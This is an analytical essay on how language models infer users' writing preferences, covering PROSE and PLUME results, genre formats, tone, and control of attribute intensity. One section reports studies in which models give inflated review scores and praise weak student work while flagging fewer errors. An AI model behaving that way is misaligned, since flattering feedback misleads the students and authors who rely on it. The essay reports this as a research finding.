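Writing new drafts should still reveal some mistakes that rereading would miss. One preference in Gröner and Chiou's experiment was "the user shortened the summary significantly". This was accurate but gave no length, and later summaries did not get shorter. If a model had immediately written another summary from this description, it might have detected that the summary was still too long.

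The loop helps weak models most. It raised the 7B model's average from 0.07 to 0.67, and GPT-4o's from about 1.04 to 1.35. Comparing the user's text with a single draft didn't help GPT-4o. Its score on summaries fell from 0.77 to 0.70, and its score on emails hardly changed.

Checking the components against earlier samples contributed less than 2 points. The deleted components were often harmless. "Be concise and direct" describes what a model does anyway, and "include personal details about characters" has no effect on an article without characters. The check also sometimes deleted useful components. For example, it removed "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user asked them often, although only the word "sparingly" was wrong.

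The preference match score is also poorly suited to measuring the benefit, since it rarely penalises unwanted additions. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found a larger effect in another test, where an agent learned which coloured shapes a user liked and collected them on a small grid. Checking added 7 points in that test, probably because a wrongly inferred preference could send the agent to the wrong object. For the writing tasks, the paper's scores imply gains of about 5 points for emails and 2 for summaries, although its text reverses these figures.

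In *PREDICT*, splitting descriptions into components barely changed the average scores, which went from 0.81 to 0.78 on summaries and from 1.09 to 1.10 on emails. But scores varied much less between runs, with the standard deviation falling from 0.13 to 0.06 for summaries and from 0.28 to 0.10 for emails. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that splitting makes errors easier to isolate but prevents the model from using more complex preferences. That could matter for a screenplay, whose features belong together.

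The order of the components affected performance more than checking them did. An early version of PROSE sorted the components by length before merging them, and it performed 11% worse on average than when it kept the model's order. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues take this as a reason to leave descriptions in the model's "own words", although sorting changes only the sequence. One of the main advantages of descriptions is that users can edit them, but a user who reorders the list might make the output worse even if the preferences stay the same.

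### The cost in tokens

A PROSE description takes much more computation to produce than to use. In each round, the model revises the description, splits it into components and writes a new draft, so five rounds take about 15 calls. The model must then rate every component against every retrieved sample. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that, to achieve the 12-point improvement, full PROSE used 5.87 times as many prompt tokens and generated 6.07 times as many output tokens as the single-round version with the same prompts.

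The real cost may be higher, because these two figures probably describe the earlier version. *PREDICT* gives the same figures, although it allowed only three rounds.

Once the description exists, writing from it uses about a tenth as many prompt tokens as writing from samples. The initial work of inferring it is therefore easier to justify for someone who will write hundreds of emails than for someone who wants three. Combining the two methods removes this advantage because the prompt must again include all the samples.

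### Descriptions inferred by newer models

In several 2026 studies, newer models describe a person's writing, mostly from real texts. These studies don't use PLUME, so their scores can't be compared with PROSE's, but they also compare descriptions with samples.

The work closest to PROSE is Patel, Kini and colleagues' *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026). They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano to write research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts in the style of the original writers. From four samples, the model fills in a form covering 28 aspects of style, including sentence length, hedging, opening moves and the use of headings. For most aspects, it records a pattern, quotes evidence for it and lists habits to avoid.

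Across three models, three tasks and three measures of word overlap, text written from this profile alone always matched the person's real text less closely than text written from the samples. But word overlap depends on content as well as style, and the samples give the model more of the person's usual vocabulary and subjects. When a model judge rated style, the profile alone did better than the samples in five of the nine combinations of model and task, worse in three, and tied in one.

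The judge's separate ratings for format are surprising after PLUME. The profile beat the samples on format in six of the nine combinations, and by 1.0 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale for reviews. But "format" here means layout rules for paragraphs, bullets, headings and capitals. The form has questions about each of these, so the model doesn't have to come up with them itself, but it has none about whether the text should be a screenplay or a tweet. The samples may also have been at a disadvantage, because Patel and colleagues mention artifacts in how the prompts present them, which they plan to remove.

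Their best method uses both writing samples and a style profile, as PROSE does. The model drafts from the samples, then revises the draft twice using the profile. But asking it to identify the author's style silently and then write from the samples gave almost the same quality with a single call. An explicit description helped mainly when the draft broke the author's formatting habits.

Real writers are also less consistent than PLUME's users. One researcher's profile, based on four impersonal abstracts, included an instruction to avoid personal pronouns, but the next abstract contained "we propose" and "we derive". The profile was much more accurate on sentence length, with a predicted average of 24 words against an actual 25.5. An accurate summary of earlier texts can therefore be wrong about the next one, which cannot happen with a simulated user whose preferences never change.

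A model may also need special training to describe style well. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, generated 1.8 million texts from known style instructions, such as "use short, punchy words". They then trained a system to recover the instructions from a numerical representation of each text's style. A model judge rated its answers 42.8% higher than those of models simply prompted to describe the text. PROSE also relies on prompting, so it may miss some preferences because its model lacks training in this task, rather than because the preferences are hard to put into words.

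*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with results from model judges. The study used Qwen 3 32B to imitate 50 bloggers, either from five of their posts or from a profile that the model had inferred from up to ten. A system trained to recognise authors gave the two kinds of imitation almost the same similarity score, 0.508 for those based on posts and 0.502 for those based on profiles. A model judge checking for five of each blogger's traits scored the profile-based imitations clearly higher, at 0.542 to 0.433.

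The bloggers' own writing scored only 0.427 on the traits, so text written from the profile was apparently more typical of the bloggers than their own posts. Sawant attributes this to circularity. One model lists the most noticeable features of the posts, and the judge has done the same, so a text written from the first list does well on the second.

PLUME avoids the most direct form of this problem because its judge uses preferences that existed before the samples. But a method that recovers the judge's own phrase, such as "be sharply critical", still has an advantage over one that picks up a harsh manner without naming it. Samples did better than descriptions on summaries despite this advantage, which makes that result more convincing. The advantage also makes it somewhat less convincing that GPT-4o did better with descriptions on emails.

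## Tweet and screenplay formats in inferred descriptions

On PLUME's summaries, GPT-4o did only slightly better on average with samples than with its own inferred descriptions, but the difference varied between users. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' user-by-user comparison, samples had the advantage for the users with the strongest preferences about structure. Their example is the forum-post user, who wants summaries written as tweets. The example in *PREDICT*, the 2024 version, is the encyclopedia user, who wants screenplays.

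Neither paper gives a separate score for the tweet or the screenplay, so the tweet user's summaries could have lost points for missing headers rather than for failing to look like tweets.

The researchers base their explanation on the logs, where they noticed that models often approximated a format with several relevant but imperfect preferences. For example, a model would infer "use emojis for emphasis" and "use 1-2 specific hashtags" instead of "write in the style of a tweet". The 2024 examples also include attention-grabbing phrasing.

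In their 2024 paper, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wrote that formats are "difficult to capture using natural language preference descriptions", but in their 2025 paper they wrote only that models are "less adept at inferring" them. The earlier claim is about language, so it would also apply to a person writing the description, whereas a better model or prompt might solve the problem described in the later one.

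### Five rounds without the word "tweet"

The 2025 paper prints the descriptions that a model wrote for three users over five rounds of PROSE. For the tweet user, they developed like this:

| Round | Contents of the description, or changes to it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, concision, symbols or emojis, emotional impact |
| 2 | Adds hashtags, and symbols for brevity |
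| 3 | Rhetorical questions become "strategic", symbols or emojis limited, one or two hashtags |
| 4 | The limit now covers only symbols, and emojis return "for emphasis" |
| 5 | "&" replaces the other symbols, fewer emojis, "highlight key themes" |

The word "tweet" never appears in the descriptions. After the second round, the model mostly adjusts quantities, particularly of emojis, which it includes, limits, brings back and then reduces. The final request for "fewer emojis" is hard to follow because it means fewer than in the previous draft, and the model writes its next draft from only the description and the article.

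The user's preferences in this example differ slightly from those in PLUME's list, which has headers and sub-headers instead of a third-person narrative. The printed example for the radio user has a similar mismatch, so both may come from an earlier version of the test. Headers make a text look less like a tweet, so their absence should, if anything, have made this tweet easier for the model to recognise. The model also missed the third-person narrative.

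The podcast user's description was more successful, naming the format from the second round on. The model then built on this by adding episode titles. The radio user's description didn't mention a "radio broadcast" until the fourth round. It first described a narrative style that addresses the reader, then added an "auditory tone" in the second round and "live storytelling" in the third.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also list individual preferences that a model had inferred for three users by the end of the refinement. Between them, the printed examples cover all five of PLUME's genre formats:

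| Genre format | Does the model name it? | Closest phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | No | hashtags, emojis, "informal and playful language" |
| Children's book | No | "childlike imagery", a lesson at the end |
| Screenplay | Yes | "simplified screenplay format" |
| Podcast | Yes | "podcast or broadcast format" |
| Old-timey radio | Yes | "classic radio broadcast" |

The model named three of the five, so it sometimes gives a name instead of listing parts. However, the researchers selected these examples and don't report how often each name appeared across all the runs.

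The difference may arise because some formats have features that few other kinds of text share. Episode titles suggest a podcast or a series, and voiceover suggests a film. Hashtags and emojis are just as common in Instagram captions as in tweets, so they give a model less evidence for naming one format.

The screenplay format fits the researchers' explanation poorly, because it was their main example in 2024 of a format that samples convey better, yet the model named it in the 2025 example. The full phrase was "a simplified screenplay format focusing on dialogue and voiceover", and the added words may have caused problems. "Simplified" could lead the writer to leave out scene headings, and if the user's other samples contained little voiceover, PROSE's check against them could delete the whole component, including the screenplay format.

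### Why a list of parts is not a genre

A genre name conveys many linked conventions at once. "Screenplay," for example, implies a particular layout, the present tense, and very little about what the characters are thinking. Many of a genre's conventions concern how the parts fit together, which a list of parts leaves out.

Suppose a model reads some screenplays and infers five preferences: state the setting, use the present tense, include dialogue, use voiceover, and mark the transitions between scenes. Another model could summarise the encyclopedia article about hot dogs like this:

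> It is noon at a ballpark in Chicago. A vendor holds up a sausage and says, "This came over from Germany, friend." A fan asks, "Got any mustard?" A narrator explains in voiceover that hot dogs began as street food for workers. We cut to New York, where everyone seems to be eating one.

This follows all five preferences but is an ordinary prose paragraph. A screenplay would begin with "EXT. BALLPARK – DAY" on its own line. The vendor's name would appear above his words, and the narrator would speak directly rather than in summary.

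A long enough list of rules, like those in screenwriting guides, can define the screenplay genre. But the list would have to be much longer than the five to eight items in the tweet user's descriptions, and a mistake in any item could spoil the result. The word "screenplay" avoids both problems because the model has seen many screenplays in training.

Conventions that occur only once in a text are also easy to miss. A short screenplay might have one scene heading but a dozen lines of slang, and a model inferring the user's habits will probably detect the slang first.

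The inferred descriptions of tweets mostly lack proportions and limits. The model's request for one or two hashtags is about right but omits that they usually come at the end. "Be concise" sets no limit. A 150-word summary is concise for a long article but about three times too long for the traditional 280-character tweet.

Even researchers sometimes describe a format only by naming it. Subbiah and colleagues, who found tweets and screenplays among the hardest styles to produce by steering, wrote a short definition of each preference for their experiments. They define sharp criticism as "critical and hostile language", but their definition for the tweet is to write the response "in the style of a tweet".

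Describing parts of a format, rather than naming it, may still be good enough for some genres. *PREDICT* acknowledges that the preference "use hashtags for emphasis" and a request for a tweet can lead to similar outcomes. This is plausible for tweets, which have few fixed conventions, especially if the judge is lenient, but much less so for screenplays, where layout matters more.

### Unrecovered and inexpressible formats

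GPT-4o scored 1.69 out of 2 on summaries when it was given the true preferences in words, well above its score with samples. This suggests that formats are not hard to express in words. A phrase as short as "write in the style of a tweet" seems to be enough.

The 1.69 is an average over four preferences, so it could hide a weak result for genre formats. Let *g* be the average rating for the genre formats and *a* the average for the other three preferences. Then

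(3*a* + *g*) / 4 = 1.69

No rating can exceed 2, so *a* is at most 2 and *g* is at least 4 × 1.69 − 3 × 2 = 0.76. Even if the genre formats caused the entire shortfall, *g* would be close to 1, the judge's rating for "somewhat exhibits". *g* is probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have followed every other preference perfectly.

The tweet is therefore an unrecovered format, meaning that a short description exists but the model failed to infer it from the samples. An inexpressible format would be one that no reasonably short description could convey. PLUME cannot contain such a format, because the simulated user receives every preference as a short phrase. The experiments therefore support the 2025 claim about inference but could not have established the 2024 claim about language.

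They also give people a good reason to name the format they want if they can.

This assumes that the user and the model interpret the format's name the same way. In PLUME they do, because GPT-4o simulates the user and, in this comparison, also writes the text. A real person might want summaries that read like their own tweets, which could be all lower case, without hashtags or emojis. If the model's tweets usually include them, the name alone would produce something the person dislikes, and they would have to add the exceptions or provide samples.

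### Why a model might miss the name

Splitting descriptions into components is probably not the main cause, since removing the split in *PREDICT* closed only about a tenth of the gap between inferred descriptions and samples on summaries. The unsplit descriptions were also less similar to the true preferences, with a BERTScore of 0.15 compared with 0.27 for split ones, although this comparison may favour split descriptions because the true preferences are also a list.

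The tweet user's description was already a list in the first round, before PROSE splits anything. The prompt for inferring preferences encourages lists because its wording calls for "a concise set of specific preferences".

The instruction to change as little as possible in each round may also discourage a model from naming the format. By the second round, the tweet user's description had seven items, and replacing most of them with "write a tweet" would be a large change, even if it made the description shorter and more accurate. The instruction to keep the original level of detail when merging descriptions could similarly lead a model to keep the hashtags and emojis as separate items.

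These instructions probably make it harder to recover from a bad start, but the model can still find a name. It added names to the podcast and radio descriptions under the same instructions, in the second and fourth rounds.

A simpler problem is that the prompts don't instruct the model to identify what kind of text the user has written. In PROSE, the model considers "writing traits from distinct quirks to broader stylistic tendencies". Gröner and Chiou give the model a list of thirteen features, including "structural elements" and "formatting preferences", which should help with headers and bullet points but not the genre. A prompt in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) covers only tone, vocabulary and sentence structure. A model that analysed a screenplay this way might describe its language as informal and its sentences as short without identifying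 it as a screenplay.

This explanation would be easy to test by adding the question "What kind of text is this?" to PROSE's prompt. If the inferred descriptions then included the tweet format in most runs and the model's scores rose, much of the difficulty with formats would come from the prompt.

The other preferences in each set may also obscure the format. PLUME's encyclopedia user wants rhymes, slang and semicolons as well as a screenplay, so the result could easily resemble a comic song or a play in verse. One inferred preference for this user combines "informal dialogue" with "consistent rhyming couplets". Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues match this description to the preference for rhyme, although the dialogue presumably comes from the screenplay format.

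The simulated tweet user's samples may not have looked much like tweets. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues inferred "be concise and direct" for this user, but PROSE deleted it after checking it against earlier samples. Real tweets should strongly confirm a preference for concision, so the simulated ones may have been rather long, perhaps because the user had to fit in three other preferences. The paper includes none of these samples. If they were long, it would be understandable that a model didn't identify the tweet format, and the result would be weaker evidence about real tweets.

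### Formats without a name

Many personal and workplace formats have no name. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents, includes a preference for journal entries that follow the template "What happened / How I felt" and another for reviews with sections for a summary, pros and cons. Neither format is a recognised genre, but both are easy to describe because a list of headings covers most of what the user wants.

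Models can recover some conventions of this kind when the prompt asks about them. Patel and colleagues obtained a style profile from a researcher's abstracts, and it correctly predicted that the next abstract would cover the problem, method, evaluation and results in that order, in one unbroken paragraph. That order is common in abstracts, however. A music reviewer's profile included the reviewer's personal sign-off word for word, but it also listed a fractional star rating that the next review didn't have.

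The task already specified an abstract or a review, so the profile only had to record how this author's version differed from others. Users whose format is close to a familiar one can likewise name the familiar format and state the differences. "Like a tweet, but with no hashtags" is short, and it keeps the conventions the user hasn't thought to mention.

Describing a format is harder when its rules depend on the content. A doctor might leave out normal test results in most notes but include them when they rule out a serious illness, and might list problems by urgency except after surgery. With Learned Format, a feature of Commure's software for writing clinical notes, users provide sample text for a section of a note template instead of writing formatting rules, and the software imitates the most recent examples. The feature suggests that some users find samples easier to provide than rules,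 but it doesn't show that samples produce better notes.

Two pages of instructions might be enough to describe even the doctor's format. Researchers could test such cases by giving a simulated user an unfamiliar template with rules that depend on the content. They could then compare texts written from the samples, from a model's inferred description, and from a description that a person wrote after reading the samples. If only the model's description failed, the model would have missed a format that can be described, as with the tweet. If both descriptions failed but the samples worked, that would be much better evidence that some formats are hard to put into words.

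## Intense emotion and sharp criticism in inferred descriptions

For some of PLUME's email users, GPT-4o matched the user's preferences better with its own inferred descriptions of them than with samples. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues think this is because those users' preferences depend more on tone. Their 2025 paper gives the example of the user who wants sharply critical emails about papers. *PREDICT*, the 2024 version, also mentions the user who wants intensely emotional emails about personal problems.

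### What the score for each user covers

The evidence is a bar chart of preference match scores for each user. Each bar averages the judge's ratings for four preferences, only one of which is for intense emotion or sharp criticism. Neither paper gives a separate score for that preference. Each bar also covers only five runs of five emails each.

The critical user's other three preferences, for short punchy sentences, parenthetical asides and assertive expressions, could explain the whole advantage. On emails, GPT-4o scored an average of 0.15 points higher with descriptions than with samples. For a user with exactly that lead, the four ratings would total only 0.6 points more with descriptions (4 × 0.15). A model that imitated the samples but sometimes left out the parenthetical asides could lose that much even if its emails were just as harsh.

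The instruction "Include alliterations" is easy for a model to follow, but a model given three distressed emails from a user could easily miss the alliteration in them.

The 2024 averages cast doubt on the idea that descriptions suit tone in general. In *PREDICT*, inferred descriptions scored 1.10 on emails and samples scored 1.11. If descriptions scored higher for the emotional and critical users, samples must have scored higher for at least one of the other two, one of whom wants blatant sarcasm and the other a highly inquisitive manner. Sarcasm is a tone just as sharp criticism is, and inquisitiveness arguably is too.

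By 2025 descriptions were ahead on average, but not in every version of PROSE. These are GPT-4o's email scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Description inferred from the user's email alone | 1.30 |
| Description revised several times against one draft | 1.33 |
| Samples | 1.40 |
| Description revised with a new draft each time, but not checked against earlier samples | 1.50 |
| Description revised with a new draft each time (full PROSE) | 1.55 |

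GPT-4o's descriptions outperformed samples only when it could test each one on a new draft. This makes sense for tone, because a phrase can name the right tone but be too weak. A model that infers "be critical" might write a mild email, compare it with the user's much harsher one, and change the phrase to "be sharply critical". It is unclear whether this happened, since the paper's printed examples of refinement all come from summary users.

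### Separating tone from subject matter

A model can apply a phrase such as "be sharply critical" to any paper, whereas a sample combines the tone with a particular subject. Suppose a user's three sample emails attack a study of eleven mice, a survey with leading questions and a mislabelled graph, and the next paper is a mathematical proof. A model given the description only has to look for faults in the proof and state them sharply. A model given the emails must first work out what they have in common, and it might copy the wrong thing, such as complaining about the sample size.

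Formats have less of this problem, because a scene heading looks much the same whatever the screenplay is about. That would explain why samples seem to work better for formats than for tones.

However, a model that infers a description has to separate tone from subject too, and it can get this wrong. For the forum-post user, who wants tweets, a model inferred "Highlight internal conflict", a preference the user did not have. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trace the mistake to the content of the posts, and people do often post on forums about difficult decisions. They give the same explanation for another inferred preference, "focus on emotional impact". The model also inferred "minimize emotionally charged phrases" for this user, which is nearly the opposite.

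PROSE's check against earlier samples is better suited to catching one-off mistakes. For example, "Include metric prefixes explicitly" came from a single encyclopedia article, and most other articles would not support it. But the forum-post user's samples all summarise forum posts, so several could confirm the preference for internal conflict.

The critical user's samples have the same limitation, since they are all based on peer reviews. A model might infer "point out flaws in the method", which describes peer reviews in general rather than this user's tone. That description would probably pass the check, and it would do no harm in the test because the next email is also about a peer review. PLUME therefore doesn't show whether a description can carry a tone over to a new kind of content, which is supposed to be the main advantage of descriptions.

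### When a value and a style always appear together

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., NeurIPS 2025) tested a similar kind of mixing. A model reads up to 40 choices that one user has made between two AI assistants. In one version, one assistant avoids harm and uses formal language, the other promotes justice and uses informal language, and the user always chooses the first. The value and the style explain these choices equally well.

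The test then breaks the link. The model has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant with informal language or a justice-promoting one with formal language. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value:

rate = (predictions that follow the value) / (all predictions)

The nine models followed the value an average of 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About 70% of the time, they followed the style or whichever other surface feature the test had linked to the value. More examples made no difference. An explicit instruction to follow the value raised the rate only to 33%, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Their reasoning often mentioned the surface feature.

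The examples supported both explanations and the style was easier to see, so following the style wasn't exactly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting from the value is not always reasonable. The models they tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones. But the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones, so there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models.

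The result suggests that a model given writing samples may pick up the writer's manner without the reason for it. For example, a reviewer who is harsh only about careless work might supply three harsh emails, all about careless papers. A model that learned only the harshness would also be harsh about a careful paper. The reviewer could prevent this with a description such as "be harsh when the authors claim more than their data support".

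The models were highly accurate when Ashkinaze and colleagues stated the values explicitly, so the difficulty was evidently in inferring them from choices. A description the user wrote would avoid that difficulty, but one that a model inferred from the three harsh emails would not.

### Two meanings of "sharply critical"

PLUME does not define its tones. The simulated user and the judge both work from the phrase "be sharply critical" and nothing else. Subbiah and colleagues' definition, "critical and hostile language", makes it a different request, because a harsh judgement of someone's work does not require hostility towards the person. Here is an email with a harsh judgement and a courteous manner:

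> Dear Dr Okafor, Thank you for sending me the manuscript. The test questions also appear in the training data, so the accuracy figures mean nothing. I don't think a revision can fix this, and I have recommended rejection.

The next email is hostile, but its judgement is favourable:

> Did anybody read this before sending it? Two of the graph labels are swapped, which a child would have noticed. Fix them, and learn to spell "Bayesian". The results are fine. Accept.

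Many people would call the first email sharply critical, but it doesn't fit Subbiah and colleagues' definition. The second is certainly hostile, though the paper's author would probably still prefer to receive it.

Several emails like the first one would show that the user wants courtesy, even if they never thought to mention it. A model that summarised those emails as "be sharply critical" would lose this information. Once the user noticed the problem, though, they could easily fix the description by adding "but stay polite".

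"Intensely emotional" is ambiguous in other ways. Subbiah and colleagues define it as using "intensely emotional language", which doesn't specify whether the emotion is grief, joy or rage. The definition also ties emotion to word choice. A widower who writes that he still sets two places at the table uses no emotional words, but his email may be more moving than one that says "I am utterly heartbroken".

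### Whether models soften criticism by default

If a phrase is ambiguous, a model is likely to fall back on its usual manner. Several studies have looked at whether that manner is milder or more positive than people's.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four open models to polish messages before sending them, while keeping the meaning. People had already rated the original messages for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. Chen and Chen trained a classifier to predict these ratings, then compared its accuracy on the original and polished versions:

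retention = corr(*r*(polished), *s*) / corr(*r*(original), *s*)

Here *s* is the human rating of the original message and *r* is the classifier's reading. A retention of 100% means that polishing made the quality no harder to detect. For irony and sentiment, the measure uses classification accuracy scores in place of correlations. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which changed 36% of the words and word pieces, were:

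| Quality | Retention |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 42% |
| Politeness | 67% |
| Distress | 86% |
| Intensity of emotion | 93% |
| Empathy | 95% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 100% |
| Irony | 101% |

The model removed much of the hostility but kept most of the emotion, and negative messages generally stayed negative. In one case, it turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a calm prediction of another incident. This resembles the difference between the two invented emails, since the model preserved the judgement better than the manner.

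Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back, which changed 21% of the text but preserved at least 89% of every social quality. The amount of softening also depends on the model. Qwen3 14B changed only 10% of the text and kept at least 94% of each quality, including toxicity.

A model asked to polish a message can reasonably remove insults. Peer reviews are a better test of whether models avoid criticism, because finding faults is part of the task. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models received the conference's reviewing guidelines and the same versions of the papers that the human reviewers had seen.

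| Reviewer | Average score for the papers | Reviews with phrases such as "highly recommend" |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 32% |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 94% |

GPT-5 gave generous scores despite raising more concerns than the human reviewers. Its reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for the human reviewers, but were also more than seven times as long.

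Two other studies of ICLR reviews differ on how general this is. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviews written entirely by models scored papers substantially higher than human reviews did, at every level of quality. But *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three companies' models on 300 submissions and found that only Gemini was generally more favourable than people. The OpenAI and Claude models scored rejected papers and those accepted as posters much as people did, but scored papers chosen for talks lower than people did.

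The evidence from teaching suggests more clearly that models lean positive. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) measured the sentiment of feedback on university students' work. Instructors' comments averaged 0.14, and a third were negative. The models' comments averaged between 0.37 and 0.40, and over 80% were positive. For students who scored between 0 and 2, about half of the models' feedback included praise, compared with 23% of the instructors'.

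The models also pointed out conceptual errors less often, in 5–7% of their feedback compared with 15% for instructors. This is more serious than a friendly tone, because a student may not learn what they got wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gives an example from statistics exams in which a model begins with "Good work" even though the student's answer is incomplete.

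In fiction, the effect seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through and had four versions of the same OLMo model continue them, from the raw model to the finished assistant. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence:

| Continuation written by | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
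|---|---|---|---|
| The original author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Raw model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Finished assistant | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The raw model wrote far too much conflict, and post-training overcorrected. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training, so the finished assistant had not lost emotion in general.

Li and colleagues also compared the raw and finished versions of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, and found much weaker overcorrection. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 33–39% of these finished models' sentences, compared with 41% of the human authors' and only about 20% of the finished OLMo model's.

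Studies of edited essays and arguments also found mixed changes in tone rather than simple softening. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models' edits increased positive language in essays by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%. In *CLEAR* (2025), the models that rewrote arguments made the English texts more negative and a set of German texts more positive.

Models thus seem to remove hostility more consistently than they remove emotion or negative opinions. A request for "critical and hostile language" probably conflicts with their default behavior more than a request for intense emotion does. But nobody in these studies asked for harshness, so the studies cannot show how a model responds when a user wants it.

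### Harshness on request, and exaggeration

PLUME does include such requests, and GPT-4o's score of 1.97 out of 2 on emails with the true preferences leaves little room for a failure on criticism. The four email users have 16 preferences between them, so GPT-4o's ratings fell short of the maximum by a total of

16 × (2 − 1.97) = 0.48

Even if sharp criticism caused the entire shortfall, its average rating would still be about 1.5, halfway between "somewhat exhibits" and "clearly exhibits". Going by the judge's ratings, a model that is mild by default can evidently still be harsh when explicitly asked.

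That opinion may be too generous, since the judge doesn't penalise excess. The lack of a penalty may also have helped descriptions in the comparison with samples. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tell the model to emphasise the preferences heavily whether it gets a description or samples. A description lists the preferences to emphasise, while samples come only with a request to write in the same style, so the instruction should lead to less exaggeration with samples. The difference should matter more for tone than for format, because an email can always be more critical, whereas extra scene headings don't make a text more of a screenplay.

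In PLUME, however, exaggeration is the right strategy. The simulated user follows the same instruction, so its emails are presumably about as extreme as those that scored 1.97. GPT-4o's imitations scored only 1.40. Some of the drop could come from the model drifting back towards its milder default, and some from missing the other preferences.

The same instruction could easily backfire with a real person. Someone whose emails contain one cutting remark among several friendly paragraphs might get the description "be sharply critical", and a model that heavily emphasised it would write something they would never send. PLUME's judge would still give that email full marks for criticism. An imitation of the samples might score lower but be much closer to what the person wanted. To detect this, the judge would have to penalise the model's email for being either harsher or milder than the user's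 own.

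## Asking for a degree of anger, warmth or formality

A judge that penalised emails for being too harsh as well as too mild would need a way to measure harshness. Users face a related problem when they want an email to be angrier than one draft but calmer than another. "Very angry" doesn't specify how angry, so a model could respond with a firm complaint or a threat to sue. Formatting requests have this problem less often. A text is usually either a screenplay or not, and a length limit can be stated exactly, such as 200 words.

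### Measuring ten levels of anger

In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can express anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness at a requested intensity. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 300 questions for each quality, such as why someone always leaves a mess in the kitchen. The researchers then asked the models to answer at ten levels of intensity, from 0 to 9.

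It is hard to say how angry a text is on a scale of 0 to 9, but fairly easy to say which of two texts is angrier. GPT-4 therefore compared answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. (For conciseness, they just counted words.) The difference between two ratings gives the probability that GPT-4 will pick text A as the angrier one:

P(A angrier than B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

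A lead of 100 points means a probability of 64%.

On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" is at the bottom, with a rating of about 860, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" is at the top, with about 2,134. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of sentences, they chose the higher-rated one about as often as the ratings predicted. The middle of the scale is less convincing. "We're not on the same page" is rated about 138 points above "I'm quite upset about this", so GPT-4 should pick it as the angrier sentence about 69% of the time, but many people would probably disagree.

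The calibration error is the average distance between the rating a model should have reached and the one it did reach. The target for level *c* lies on a straight line between the lowest and highest ratings:

target(*c*) = *R*<sub>min</sub> + (*c*/9)(*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>)

Suppose the scale runs from 900 to 2,160, so that each level is 140 points above the last. A model gets requests for levels 3, 6 and 9:

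| Requested level | Target rating | Average rating of the answers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,320 | 1,320 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,740 | 1,600 | 140 |
| 9 | 2,160 | 1,880 | 280 |

The average error is 140 points, or one level. The answers are in the right order, but the angriest ones reach only level 7.

### The same phrase in different models

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of putting the levels into words. In the first, they wrote 20 candidate phrases for each quality, such as "mildly annoyed" and "extremely enraged", and kept the ones that worked best for the model in question. In the second, they chose the phrases using all the other models. The third used the same ten adverbs for every quality, from "extremely not" to "extremely". These are GPT-4's calibration errors, which appear to be in levels:

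| Quality | Phrases chosen for GPT-4 | Phrases chosen for other models | Ordinary adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

Ordinary adverbs more than doubled the error for formality. The comparison is a little unfair because half the list consists of phrases like "a little bit not", which hardly anyone would use in a request. The adverbs also weren't improved through selection. The second column is better evidence that wording depends on the model, since its phrases came from the same candidates.

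Some of the best phrases are strange. For level 3 of formality, GPT-4 did best with "highly inappropriate", which doesn't describe a level of formality. Llama 2 70B did best with "neural", presumably the paper's misprint of "neutral". The best phrases also sometimes changed order between models, so a phrase that sounds stronger can produce a weaker text.

Even the phrases chosen for GPT-4 were right only on average. Its answers at a given level of formality had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the same phrase could easily produce a noticeably more formal answer to one question than to another.

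These results matter for inferred descriptions. PROSE's repeated drafts could help find a phrase that produces the right amount of anger in one model, but the same phrase might produce too much or too little in another model, or in the next version of the same one.

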